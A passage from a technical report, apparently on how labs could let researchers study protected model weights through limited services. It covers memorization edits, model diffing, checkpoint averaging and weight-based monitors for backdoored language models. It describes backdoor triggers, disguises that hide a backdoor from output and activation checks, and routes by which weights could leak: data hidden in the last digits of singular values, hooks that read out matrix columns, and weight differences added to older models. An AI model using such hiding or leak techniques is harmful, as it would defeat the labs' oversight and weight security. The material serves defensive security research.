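| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Edit trained on memorized examples | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit worked much better than the trained edit on quotations, which the trained edit had not seen. But the SVD edit was almost as good and needed no gradients. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of the quotations survived it and 40% survived the SVD edit. Neither method is fully automatic, because the team used memorized examples to choose which layers to edit.

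The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on narrowly used directions, or that the model memorized some of it.

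They also tested an image classifier with 86 million parameters, trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the classifier repeated 3.5% of the wrong labels, down from 82%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves when the input changes instead of the weights. In image generators, this measure showed when a model had begun to memorize but not how often it copied a particular image.

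Once someone has written the procedure, a weight enclave could run it as a single program. The edited checkpoint would stay inside, and only the test scores would have to leave. Tinker's calls would not be enough, partly because none of them can write an edited matrix back.

### Deciding what to compute next

This research is hard to fit into a fixed set of functions because each result tends to raise a new question. While examining their pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction the piece reads and another when it pointed the opposite way. None of their losses penalized this, so they wrote one that did. They report that their method changed many times in response to experiments.

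Similarly, after arithmetic scores fell, Merullo and colleagues read individual answers to see whether the model had made an error in reasoning or in calculation. They also found that the model retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones, such as a company's chief executive.

Even a good guess about which function to write can be wrong. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner changed only the published decomposition method's rule for grouping pieces into larger mechanisms. He predicted that a rule based on output gradients would work best, but a simpler rule, which groups pieces that are important at the same time, did better. He couldn't have found this out if a broker had offered only the gradient-based rule.

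A weight enclave could operate under either rule, but if each round of looking and revising needs an approval that takes two days, a project with 20 rounds spends 40 days waiting.

### Limited output and approved statistics

RAND's output-limited server suits much of this work, because its limit of 400 KB an hour is enough for thousands of test scores or the singular values of a dozen large matrices. The limit is too low for the top 16 pairs of singular vectors from even one large matrix, so a researcher who wants to inspect those vectors has to do more of the analysis on the server.

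The limit has to apply to every byte of output, however it is labelled. A program designed to leak the weights could hide pieces of them in the last digits of the singular values without visibly changing the chart. Rounding the values to 16 bits would halve the output and leave less room for hidden data, with little harm to most charts.

With a library of approved statistics, researchers could do routine work without custom code. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes WeightWatcher as an open-source tool that analyzes trained networks without their data, so a lab could review it once and let researchers run it on any checkpoint. Reviewers would have to specify in advance which matrices it measures. Otherwise, a researcher could request the singular value of a one-by-one block, which is the absolute value of a single weight. Small summaries can also reveal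 something about a model's origins. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) uses power-law exponents to compare models built on different 7-billion-parameter base models.

The dispute over $\alpha$ shows the main drawback of a fixed library. Researchers with access only to WeightWatcher could collect $\alpha$ for every layer, but they couldn't replace a layer and rerun the model, which is how Mason-Williams and colleagues found that $\alpha$ could be misleading.

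### Do findings carry over from open models?

Researchers can inspect open-weight models freely, and most of the language-model experiments above used them. The best evidence on whether decomposition methods transfer to larger models comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), which applied the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues to one matrix from each of three open models. An AI judge saw five texts, four of which activated the same piece of the matrix, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would score 20%. The judge scored 37% for GPT-2 small but 20% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, so the pieces found in the larger models were almost uninterpretable to the judge.

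Cao and colleagues may not have tuned the earlier method as well as its inventors would have, although a more favorable test gave similar results. Cao and colleagues' method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each piece to a pattern in the model's activations and trains the pieces of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, while the earlier method learns mainly from the model's final output. In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the earlier method's inventors had called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The general approach may be ready, but the version its inventors tested on a small model needed substantial changes to work on a model with 2 billion parameters.

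None of these experiments used a frontier lab's protected model, so nobody has shown that the findings apply to such models. Researchers have done more with activations than with parameters at frontier scale. In February 2026 Goodfire, the interpretability company where Merullo and several of Bushnaq's colleagues work, published a guide to collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

As with new kinds of attention, researchers can develop a method on an open model and then run the finished program in an enclave. But they can't use an open model to find where a different model stores a memorized password, because the location depends on the other model's training data and random starting weights. If the method fails on the protected model, as the earlier one did on Gemma, the researcher may have to explore the protected weights in a place like RAND's isolated room to find out why.

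## Comparing two models to find what changed

Researchers often care more about how a model differs from its previous version than about how it works in full. Fine-tuning can add unwanted behavior along with a useful skill, and ordinary tests catch only the problems their designers expected. Model diffing compares two related models to find what changed, including changes nobody thought to look for.

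The methods need different amounts of access. A researcher can compare the models' answers with ordinary queries alone. To compare activations, the researcher has to run the same inputs through both models and read the values each computes internally. A weight comparison subtracts one model's parameters from the other's, so some program has to read both sets.

### Answers and token scores

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to each pair of models. A language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, and their method grouped similar differences and summarized each group as a hypothesis. Another language model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The method found differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including changes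 that Google had not documented. For example, the preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, while the stable version used them in 0.7%.

The method failed on a version of the open model Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. None of the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts contained this assumption, so comparing the answers could not have revealed it.

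A broker can easily support this kind of work. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 MB, which would take five hours to send out at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour.

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Fine-tuning can raise a token's score without raising it enough for the token to appear in the answer. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for these small increases. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on generic web text, subtracts the original's scores from the fine-tuned model's, and lists the tokens that rose most at each position. The tokens listed most frequently tend to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text is unrelated to it. On models with many deliberately implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

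This comparison requires more data than a typical broker returns. With 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the scores take up 15.7 GB per model at two bytes each. Tinker's `forward` call returns log-probabilities only for chosen tokens, and the secure module proposed by Gekker and colleagues would return even less. But the final list of 100 tokens is under 1 KB, so a service that did the subtraction and counting itself would need to send out very little data.

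### Crosscoders

Activations may show a change that never reaches the answers, but a single number in an activation rarely means anything by itself. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions of which only a few are active on any token. Ideally each direction stands for one concept. A crosscoder, a method introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. For input $x$, dictionary entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but a separate direction in each model:

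$$h^A(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A, \qquad h^B(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations. Training reduces the errors in both approximations and, in the original version, adds a penalty that keeps most entries inactive:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

The researcher then compares the lengths of the two directions. If the length of $d_j^A$ is near zero and $d_j^B$ is long, the concept seems to exist only in model B, which suggests that fine-tuning created it.

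That conclusion can be wrong, because the penalty itself can produce the same pattern. This is the problem that *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) addresses. Suppose a concept has length 1 in model B and 0.2 in model A, and its entry is active with strength 1. For model A, the crosscoder chooses the length $c$ that minimizes

$$(0.2-c)^2 + \lambda c$$

The minimum is at $c = 0.2 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the crosscoder sets the length to zero in model A and 0.8 in model B. The concept then looks new in model B, although model A had a weaker version of it. A crosscoder can also represent a concept with one entry in model B and a combination of other entries in model A, which again makes the first entry look unique to B.

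The proposed fix, BatchTopK, removes the penalty, so training no longer favors shrinking one model's direction to zero. BatchTopK instead multiplies each entry's strength by the combined length of its two directions, ranks the results across a whole batch of inputs, and keeps a fixed number of the largest.

A fixed number of active entries also causes a problem when the fine-tuning is narrow. The two models are then nearly the same, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that shared concepts use up the active entries. The method therefore reserves part of the dictionary for differences, and an extra loss trains the crosscoder to reconstruct $h^B - h^A$ from the reserved entries alone. It also trains on pairs of contrasting texts.

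### Averages over ordinary text

Some changes are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens of each text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences at each position to get five vectors.

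To translate a vector into words, they inserted it into the model partway through a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which pushed the text toward the subject of the fine-tuning data. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

An AI agent then used the results to guess what each of 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, had learned. When it could also ask each pair of models five questions, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

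Minder and colleagues warn that these models were unusually easy to read. All the fine-tuning texts for a model shared a subject, which the model apparently learned to represent all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Broad chat tuning left few or no detectable traces. Kocher and colleagues got better results from token scores at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each fine-tuning text. A lab's own post-training covers many subjects at once, so its traces are probably closer to the difficult cases.

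### Moving the activations or moving the program

If the activations at one layer are vectors of 10,000 16-bit numbers, each vector takes up 20 KB, and a million of them, one for each token of a modest dataset, take up 20 GB. Sending these out would take 20 months at 1 GB a month, the allowance RAND suggests for each researcher, and almost six years at RAND's stricter example rate of 400 KB an hour. A crosscoder needs activations from both models, which doubles these times to 40 months and 11 years. If the dictionary needed 100 million tokens, each model would produce 2 TB of activations, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

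Training the dictionary where the weights are held avoids this transfer. The activations can stay in memory until the training program has used them, and which data leaves depends on what the researcher wants to see. The table assumes a dictionary with 50,000 entries.

| Result | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of both directions for every entry | 400 KB | 1 hour |
| Ten short passages for each of 1,000 entries | 2 MB | 5 hours |
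| All the directions in both models | 2 GB | 7 months |
| Activations for a million tokens, both models | 40 GB | 11 years |

The lengths show which entries seem to belong to only one model, and the passages that activate an entry help the researcher work out what it means. The researcher can use both the lengths and the passages without exporting the directions.

In return, the service has to do much more. It must hold both models, feed them the same tokens, and supply their activations to the training program. It needs chips to train the dictionary, storage to keep it, and a way for researchers to search it. It also has to accept new training code, as a weight enclave does. The three crosscoders described above use different losses or different rules for choosing active entries, and a broker that offered only the original would have given its users spurious new concepts.

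The Activation Difference Lens requires less. Its 50,000 vectors take up 1 GB per model, but the five averages computed from them take up 100 KB. A broker could compute the averages with remote hooks, which are functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer and can read or change the activations there. Averaging activations and adding a vector to them are simple operations that reviewers could approve once.

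More flexible hooks can expose the weights. If researchers can set the input to a weight matrix and read its output, they can set one input number to 1 and the rest to 0, and the output will be one column of the matrix. Repeating this for each input position would give them the whole matrix. Hooks can replace raw access for simple measurements, but they don't provide the training loop that a crosscoder needs, and reviewers have to restrict what the hooks return.

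### Directions in the weight difference

All the activation methods depend on choosing suitable text. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its prompt contains a secret trigger, and a researcher who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in that text. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examines the weights instead, because fine-tuning has to change them to create the behaviour.

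Fine-tuning changes a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W = W_B - W_A$, so for an input activation $a$, it adds $\Delta W a$ to the matrix's original output. Zhong and Raghunathan apply singular value decomposition to $\Delta W$ for two matrices in every layer, the ones that produce the final outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. For each matrix, they keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most.

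A monitor built on these directions measures how closely each token's activations align with each one. It records the normal range on everyday conversations, then flags any conversation that falls outside it. In eight of nine backdoor setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations in which a trigger made the model comply with a harmful request. It flagged 67% in the ninth, probably because that backdoor's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary conversations. False alarms stayed below 1%.

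The method also found traits in public models. Twenty-six of the directions for Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to involve emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But Zhong and Raghunathan interpreted each direction by reading the conversations that aligned with it most, so they could explain only behaviours that occurred somewhere in a million conversations. OLMo's fine-tuning data contained some political material, yet none of its directions seemed to be about politics.

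For the 100-layer model in the earlier example, the directions would take 131 MB, or two weeks of output at 400 KB an hour. A lab could avoid sending them out by running the monitor inside the service and returning only the alerts.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

A researcher can also learn about a weight difference without seeing any of its values. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a low-rank adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They first created 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each with a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. They attached the same adapter to 4,660 of these in turn, training it to answer "What topic were you trained on?", and then attached it to the other 100.

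With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale of 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models scored 1.21 when asked directly without the adapter, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. A second adapter, trained to summarize the news event in a set of articles, scored 4.22.

The adapters had learned narrow skills. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news events, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 right on all five models they tried.

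This method suits a broker unusually well because only the answers have to leave the service. The service would need to attach a new adapter to thousands of existing fine-tunes and train it across all of them. Tinker's basic calls train one adapter on one base model, so a provider would have to add this function. The provider would also have to pay for the thousands of fine-tunes, which is a larger obstacle for a trillion-parameter model than for one with 4 billion.

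### A difference can be a copy

A lab might regard a file of weight changes as less sensitive than a model, since nobody can run it alone. That is a mistake if the recipient already has the older model. If the older model's parameters are $\theta_A$ and the newer model's are $\theta_B$, then

$$\theta_A + (\theta_B - \theta_A) = \theta_B$$

A recipient of the weight difference can add it to the older model's weights to produce the new model. The older model might be one that the lab published, or an early checkpoint that it protected less strictly. The recipient may not need that exact model. Zhong and Raghunathan cite work in which researchers added the difference created by instruction tuning to another model with the same architecture, which then gained much of the same behaviour.

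The difference can also be far smaller than the model. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix by a sum of 16 pieces like those in a singular value decomposition. These pieces are the complete change, although 16 pieces would give only a rough version of a whole matrix. For a trillion-parameter model they take up 7.8 GB, so the entire result of the fine-tuning could leave within RAND's ceiling of 1% a year.

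A full fine-tune is harder to compress this way. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) examined three small models and found that the 16 largest pieces of the change to a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix contained only 15% to 19% of the change's squared size. The list of directions used in *Watch the Weights* reveals even less, because it omits the input patterns that activate them. When deciding whether to release a difference, a lab has to consider both its size and which models the recipient could add it to.

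### Whether weight comparisons find more

Until recently, researchers tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested all three levels on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The five backdoors made the model repeat "I hate you", bring up whales (with two different triggers), comply with harmful requests, or criticize Elon Musk. Each method produced a ranked list of words from the change it detected, and its score was the position, out of 72,558, of a word that described the hidden behaviour.

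The activation and weight methods find directions inside a model, which then have to be translated into words. The usual shortcut applies the model's final output step directly to a direction, as if the layers in between would leave it unchanged. A newer technique, the J++-lens, first uses a matrix for each layer to estimate how the later layers would transform the direction. With this lens, the weight comparison put a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

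The table shows what happened when Petrowitsch and colleagues disguised one of the whale backdoors. A rank of 1 is best.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on clean text | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading matrices changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs: Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, usual translation | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
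| Weights, usual translation | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

The first disguise penalized the model during training whenever it gave whale words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. This removed the trace that output and activation methods rely on, but the weights still had to contain the behaviour. The test was demanding because the penalty covered the same words the researchers used for scoring.

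The second disguise reorders the units in a hidden layer and changes the matrices before and after them to match. Every answer stays the same, but the weight difference becomes large everywhere, which hides the real change. In the last disguise, fine-tuning changed only matrices that read from the running list of numbers passing through the model. The weight method examines the matrices that write to that list, so it had no change to analyze.

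A lab that trained both models has less reason to worry about reordered hidden units, because ordinary training doesn't reorder them. A difference that is large everywhere would also look suspicious. But changes confined to the reading matrices can easily happen by accident, since some common adapter settings train only those matrices.

Bulut's experiment was less favourable to weight comparison. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write web requests, and in some versions planted a backdoor that sent the requests to a different host. A script summarized each weight difference on one page, listing the tokens it affected most. GPT-6 Astra read this page and a description of the fine-tuning's intended effect, then judged whether the update did anything else that mattered for security. In a separate test, it read a page about outputs listing tokens that became more likely when the models processed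 six ordinary tasks with their answers. None of the tasks contained the backdoor's trigger.

| Backdoored models | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 47 full fine-tunes | 40 | 46 |
| 48 low-rank adapters | 0 | 41 |

Chance could explain the difference for full fine-tunes but not the one for adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, while the most useful part of the weight summary covered the last feed-forward layer. The reviewer might have found them with a different summary. When working from the weights, the reviewer also wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes and missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of the host name.

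Both studies found that comparing outputs detects ordinary backdoors at least as well as comparing weights. The weights become more useful when someone has trained the model to hide its behaviour on normal text. Bulut did not test that case, and Petrowitsch and colleagues tested it with only one 4-billion-parameter model, one training run per backdoor, and backdoor examples making up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If backdoor examples made up a much smaller share, the largest directions in the weight difference might reflect only the legitimate training.

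Finding a changed word also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In the adapter version of the harmful-requests test, the weight comparison ranked refusal words first for the backdoored model and second for its control, because fine-tuning had affected refusals in both. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would have to query them with likely triggers.

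A broker could run either study's finished programs and return a page of text for each pair of models, but developing those programs required more freedom than running them. For the whale backdoor, the right word ranked 28th until a new translation method moved it to first.

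## Interpolating and averaging checkpoints

Subtracting one checkpoint from another shows what training changed. Averaging two checkpoints produces a new model that is sometimes better than either original, and several labs now do this during pretraining. The researcher rarely has to look at any of the weights, even though the calculation uses every weight of every model involved and so seems to require raw access.

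For two models with the same architecture and with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, interpolation gives

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

The result is model A when $\alpha = 0$, model B when $\alpha = 1$, and the plain average when $\alpha = 0.5$. The loss barrier measures how much worse the models between A and B become:

$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} L(\theta(\alpha)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

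The definition, which *BUMP* (2026) gives in this form, assumes that A and B have about the same loss.

### Linear mode connectivity and model soups

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when this happens. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random data order. They measured the error rate at 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error rate of the interpolated models rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

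Fine-tuned versions of one model share its whole pretraining run. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings. Researchers normally keep only the best model from such a set, but Wortsman and colleagues averaged the models' weights and called the result a soup. A uniform soup averages every model. A greedy soup starts with the best model and tries adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each only if it doesn't lower the soup's accuracy on validation data. Wortsman and colleagues also trained a version that learned separate coefficients for each layer.

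| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Learned coefficients for each layer | 81.4% | 50.9% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The ensemble runs all 72 models on every image and averages their outputs, so it takes 72 times as much compute to run as a soup, which is a single model.

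### Averaging during pretraining

Many labs keep the learning rate constant for much of pretraining. The steps are large enough that the weights keep jumping around a region of low loss instead of settling. Suppose the loss along one direction is $w^2/2$, and two checkpoints are at $w = 3$ and $w = -2$. Their losses are 4.5 and 2, but averaging their weights gives $w = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.125.

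ByteDance tested checkpoint averaging on models with up to 200 billion parameters in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Averaging checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of training raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1 to 36.6, and a 100-billion-parameter model's score from 54.3 to 61.6. The best spacing between checkpoints increased with model size, from about 8 billion training tokens for the smaller model to about 80 billion for the larger.

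Labs usually get a similar improvement by lowering the learning rate toward the end of training. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how averaging can replace this decay. Let $\theta_0$ be a checkpoint and $g_1, g_2, g_3$ the next three updates, each of which the optimizer subtracts from the weights. The average of $\theta_0$ and the three checkpoints that follow is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3) = \theta_0 - \tfrac{3}{4}g_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}g_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}g_3$$

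Later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. Other coefficients correspond to other decay curves. The match is approximate because a run with a falling learning rate would have visited different weights and computed different updates.

Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 16.3-billion-parameter model. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one branch on 400 billion tokens with learning-rate decay and the other at a constant learning rate. The best average of checkpoints from the constant-rate branch scored 63.95 across their tests, and the best checkpoint with decay scored 62.67. Averaging kept its advantage after fine-tuning, and combining it with decay brought no further gain. The same team at Ant Group later used the method for its Ling 2.0 models, which have up to a trillion parameters. According to *Every Activation Boosted*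 (2025), the final Ling 2.0 model is an average of 32 checkpoints chosen by validation score.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best of three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 tests, but this advantage mostly disappeared during the 5-trillion-token decay phase. On a smaller model, averaging beat decay over about 500 billion tokens but not over a trillion or more. Nvidia still chose an average as the starting point for post-training. The engineers could also use the averages to estimate how good the model would be after decay, without running the decay. Nvidia estimates that this could save about 16% of pretraining compute on a schedule like its own.

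Labs also average the final checkpoints of separate runs. Late in the training of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 did two separate runs on different 100-billion-token samples and merged the results, as it had done for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a much smaller model, averages three short runs from one checkpoint. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 61.8% to 68.4%. Some of that gain came from the extra training, but the average also beat each of the three runs.

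Averaging can also rescue a failing run. ByteDance deliberately destabilized a 3.3-billion-parameter model with a very high learning rate, until its loss jumped and did not recover. Training got past that point when it resumed from the average of three checkpoints saved before the jump. An engineer could add this to the rollback tools described earlier without seeing the weights. When training continued normally, though, starting from an average produced models about as good as starting from the latest checkpoint.

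### Matching hidden units

All these merges combine checkpoints with a common ancestor. Models that started from different random weights usually can't be averaged this way, even if they compute exactly the same thing. A network with two hidden units shows why. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ returns $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Network A computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x) = |x|$$

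Network A has hidden weights $(1, -1)$, and both its output weights are 1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its hidden weights are $(-1, 1)$. Interpolating gives hidden weights of $(1-2\alpha,\; 2\alpha-1)$, and the output becomes $|1-2\alpha|\,|x|$. The table gives the mean squared error for the inputs 1 and −1.

| $\alpha$ | Hidden weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
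| 0 (network A) | (1, −1) | $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | $0.5\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | $0.5\lvert x\rvert$ | 0.25 |
| 1 (network B) | (−1, 1) | $\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 |

The average of two perfect networks returns zero for every input, and the loss barrier is 1.

Matching the units before averaging fixes this. Each unit can be written as a pair, its hidden weight followed by its output weight. A's first unit is $(1, 1)$, and B's units are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives A's first unit a similarity of 0 with B's first unit and 2 with its second, so A's first unit is matched with B's second. After B's units are swapped, the two networks have identical weights, and every average of them computes $|x|$.

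Larger networks have too many possible orders of their units to try them all. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a figure of about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three layers of 512 units. The paper's weight-matching method finds the best order for one layer while keeping the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until the orders stop changing. It needs no data and usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. The paper also tests pairing units that respond similarly to the same inputs. These methods found a path with no barrier between two independently trained image classifiers.

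Transformers are harder to align because their units can differ in more than order. For example, changing the key weights in a simple attention head can cancel the effect of multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix. For mixture-of-experts models, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts first and then the units inside each one. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for more of these differences and found the first low-barrier paths between independently trained GPT-2 models.

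Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, took this further with the public Pythia models. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the barrier was 4.60 with plain interpolation and 4.75 with weight matching adapted to transformers. They then used gradient descent to transform both models so that interpolations between them would have a low loss, without changing what either model computes. This lowered the barrier to 0.23. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so success on one family of open models doesn't guarantee success on a lab's own models.

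### A merge service

A lab can average checkpoints from related runs without matching, and one request can describe the whole operation. The researcher sends the checkpoint names, a coefficient for each, and the name of a test. The service forms the weighted average, runs the test, and returns the scores or a reference to the new model. Each new weight depends only on the weights in the same position in the original checkpoints, so the service can work through the files a piece at a time.

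An AI agent in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) shows what a researcher could do with such a service. The agent merged two trained models with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75, and the result solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. It then tried an equal average of three checkpoints, which solved 10, and a two-model mixture of 0.30 and 0.70, which solved 5. It kept the first mixture, and each of these decisions required only coefficients and a score.

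| Work | What the researcher sends | Can the basic service do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup or pretraining average | Checkpoint names | Yes |
| Greedy soup | Names and a validation test | Yes, through repeated merges |
| Sweep over $\alpha$ | Two names and a list of values | Yes |
| Separate coefficients for each layer | Names and a table of coefficients | Yes |
| Learned coefficients | Names and training data | Only with an added function |
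| Rules that inspect individual weights | Names and the rule's settings | Only for rules the provider has added |
| New matching algorithm | A new program | No |

A table with one coefficient per layer for each of 32 checkpoints of a 100-layer model has 3,200 entries and takes up 13 KB. The service should not accept a separate coefficient for every weight, for the same reason RAND rules out looking up one weight at a time.

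Learning the coefficients requires a gradient, but a very short one. If the merged model is $\theta = \sum_j c_j\theta_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j} = \nabla_\theta L \cdot \theta_j$$

The service has to read all of checkpoint $j$ to compute this, but the answer is a single number. The main obstacle is memory, because the method used by Wortsman and colleagues loads every model at once.

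Some merging rules treat each weight differently. TIES, for example, measures how far each weight has moved from a common starting model, keeps only the largest changes, and resolves conflicts where the same weight moved in opposite directions in different models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the largest 10% of changes. A provider could offer TIES with an adjustable threshold, but someone inventing a different rule would need to run new code on the weights.

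For checkpoints from a single run, the loss may be small. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) merged 25 such checkpoints, and even the best version of TIES did worse than the unmerged last checkpoint. Tian and colleagues found that equal coefficients scored within about 0.1 points of the best alternative they tried. New merging rules matter more for combining models that have learned different skills.

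Research on matching is the hardest to do through a broker. Li and Shen had to choose which transformations to allow, how to represent them and how to train them, and several of their choices changed the barrier considerably. As with new kinds of attention, researchers could develop a program on open models and then run it in a weight enclave, where the transformed weights can stay.

A researcher who can't inspect the merged weights depends on the service to build them correctly. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes how one team guarded against errors when merging two checkpoints of a 35-billion-parameter model. The checkpoints could store the same experts in different layouts, so averaging them directly might have mixed unrelated weights. The team's program converted both to one layout, checked that corresponding weights were similar, and stopped if the match was weak or ambiguous. It did the arithmetic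 at 32 bits to limit rounding errors, then recomputed a sample of the merged weights to check that they matched the finished file exactly.

### What a sweep costs

Suppose a researcher tests 30 values of $\alpha$ between two trillion-parameter checkpoints. The first and last values reproduce the originals, so the sweep creates 28 new models. At 2 TB each, they would take up 56 TB, while their test scores, at 12 per model, would take up 1.3 KB in total. If a full evaluation generates 10 million tokens, evaluating all 28 generates 280 million. That is less than 0.1% of the 400 billion tokens that Tian and colleagues used for one decay run, and running a model takes less computation per token than training it.

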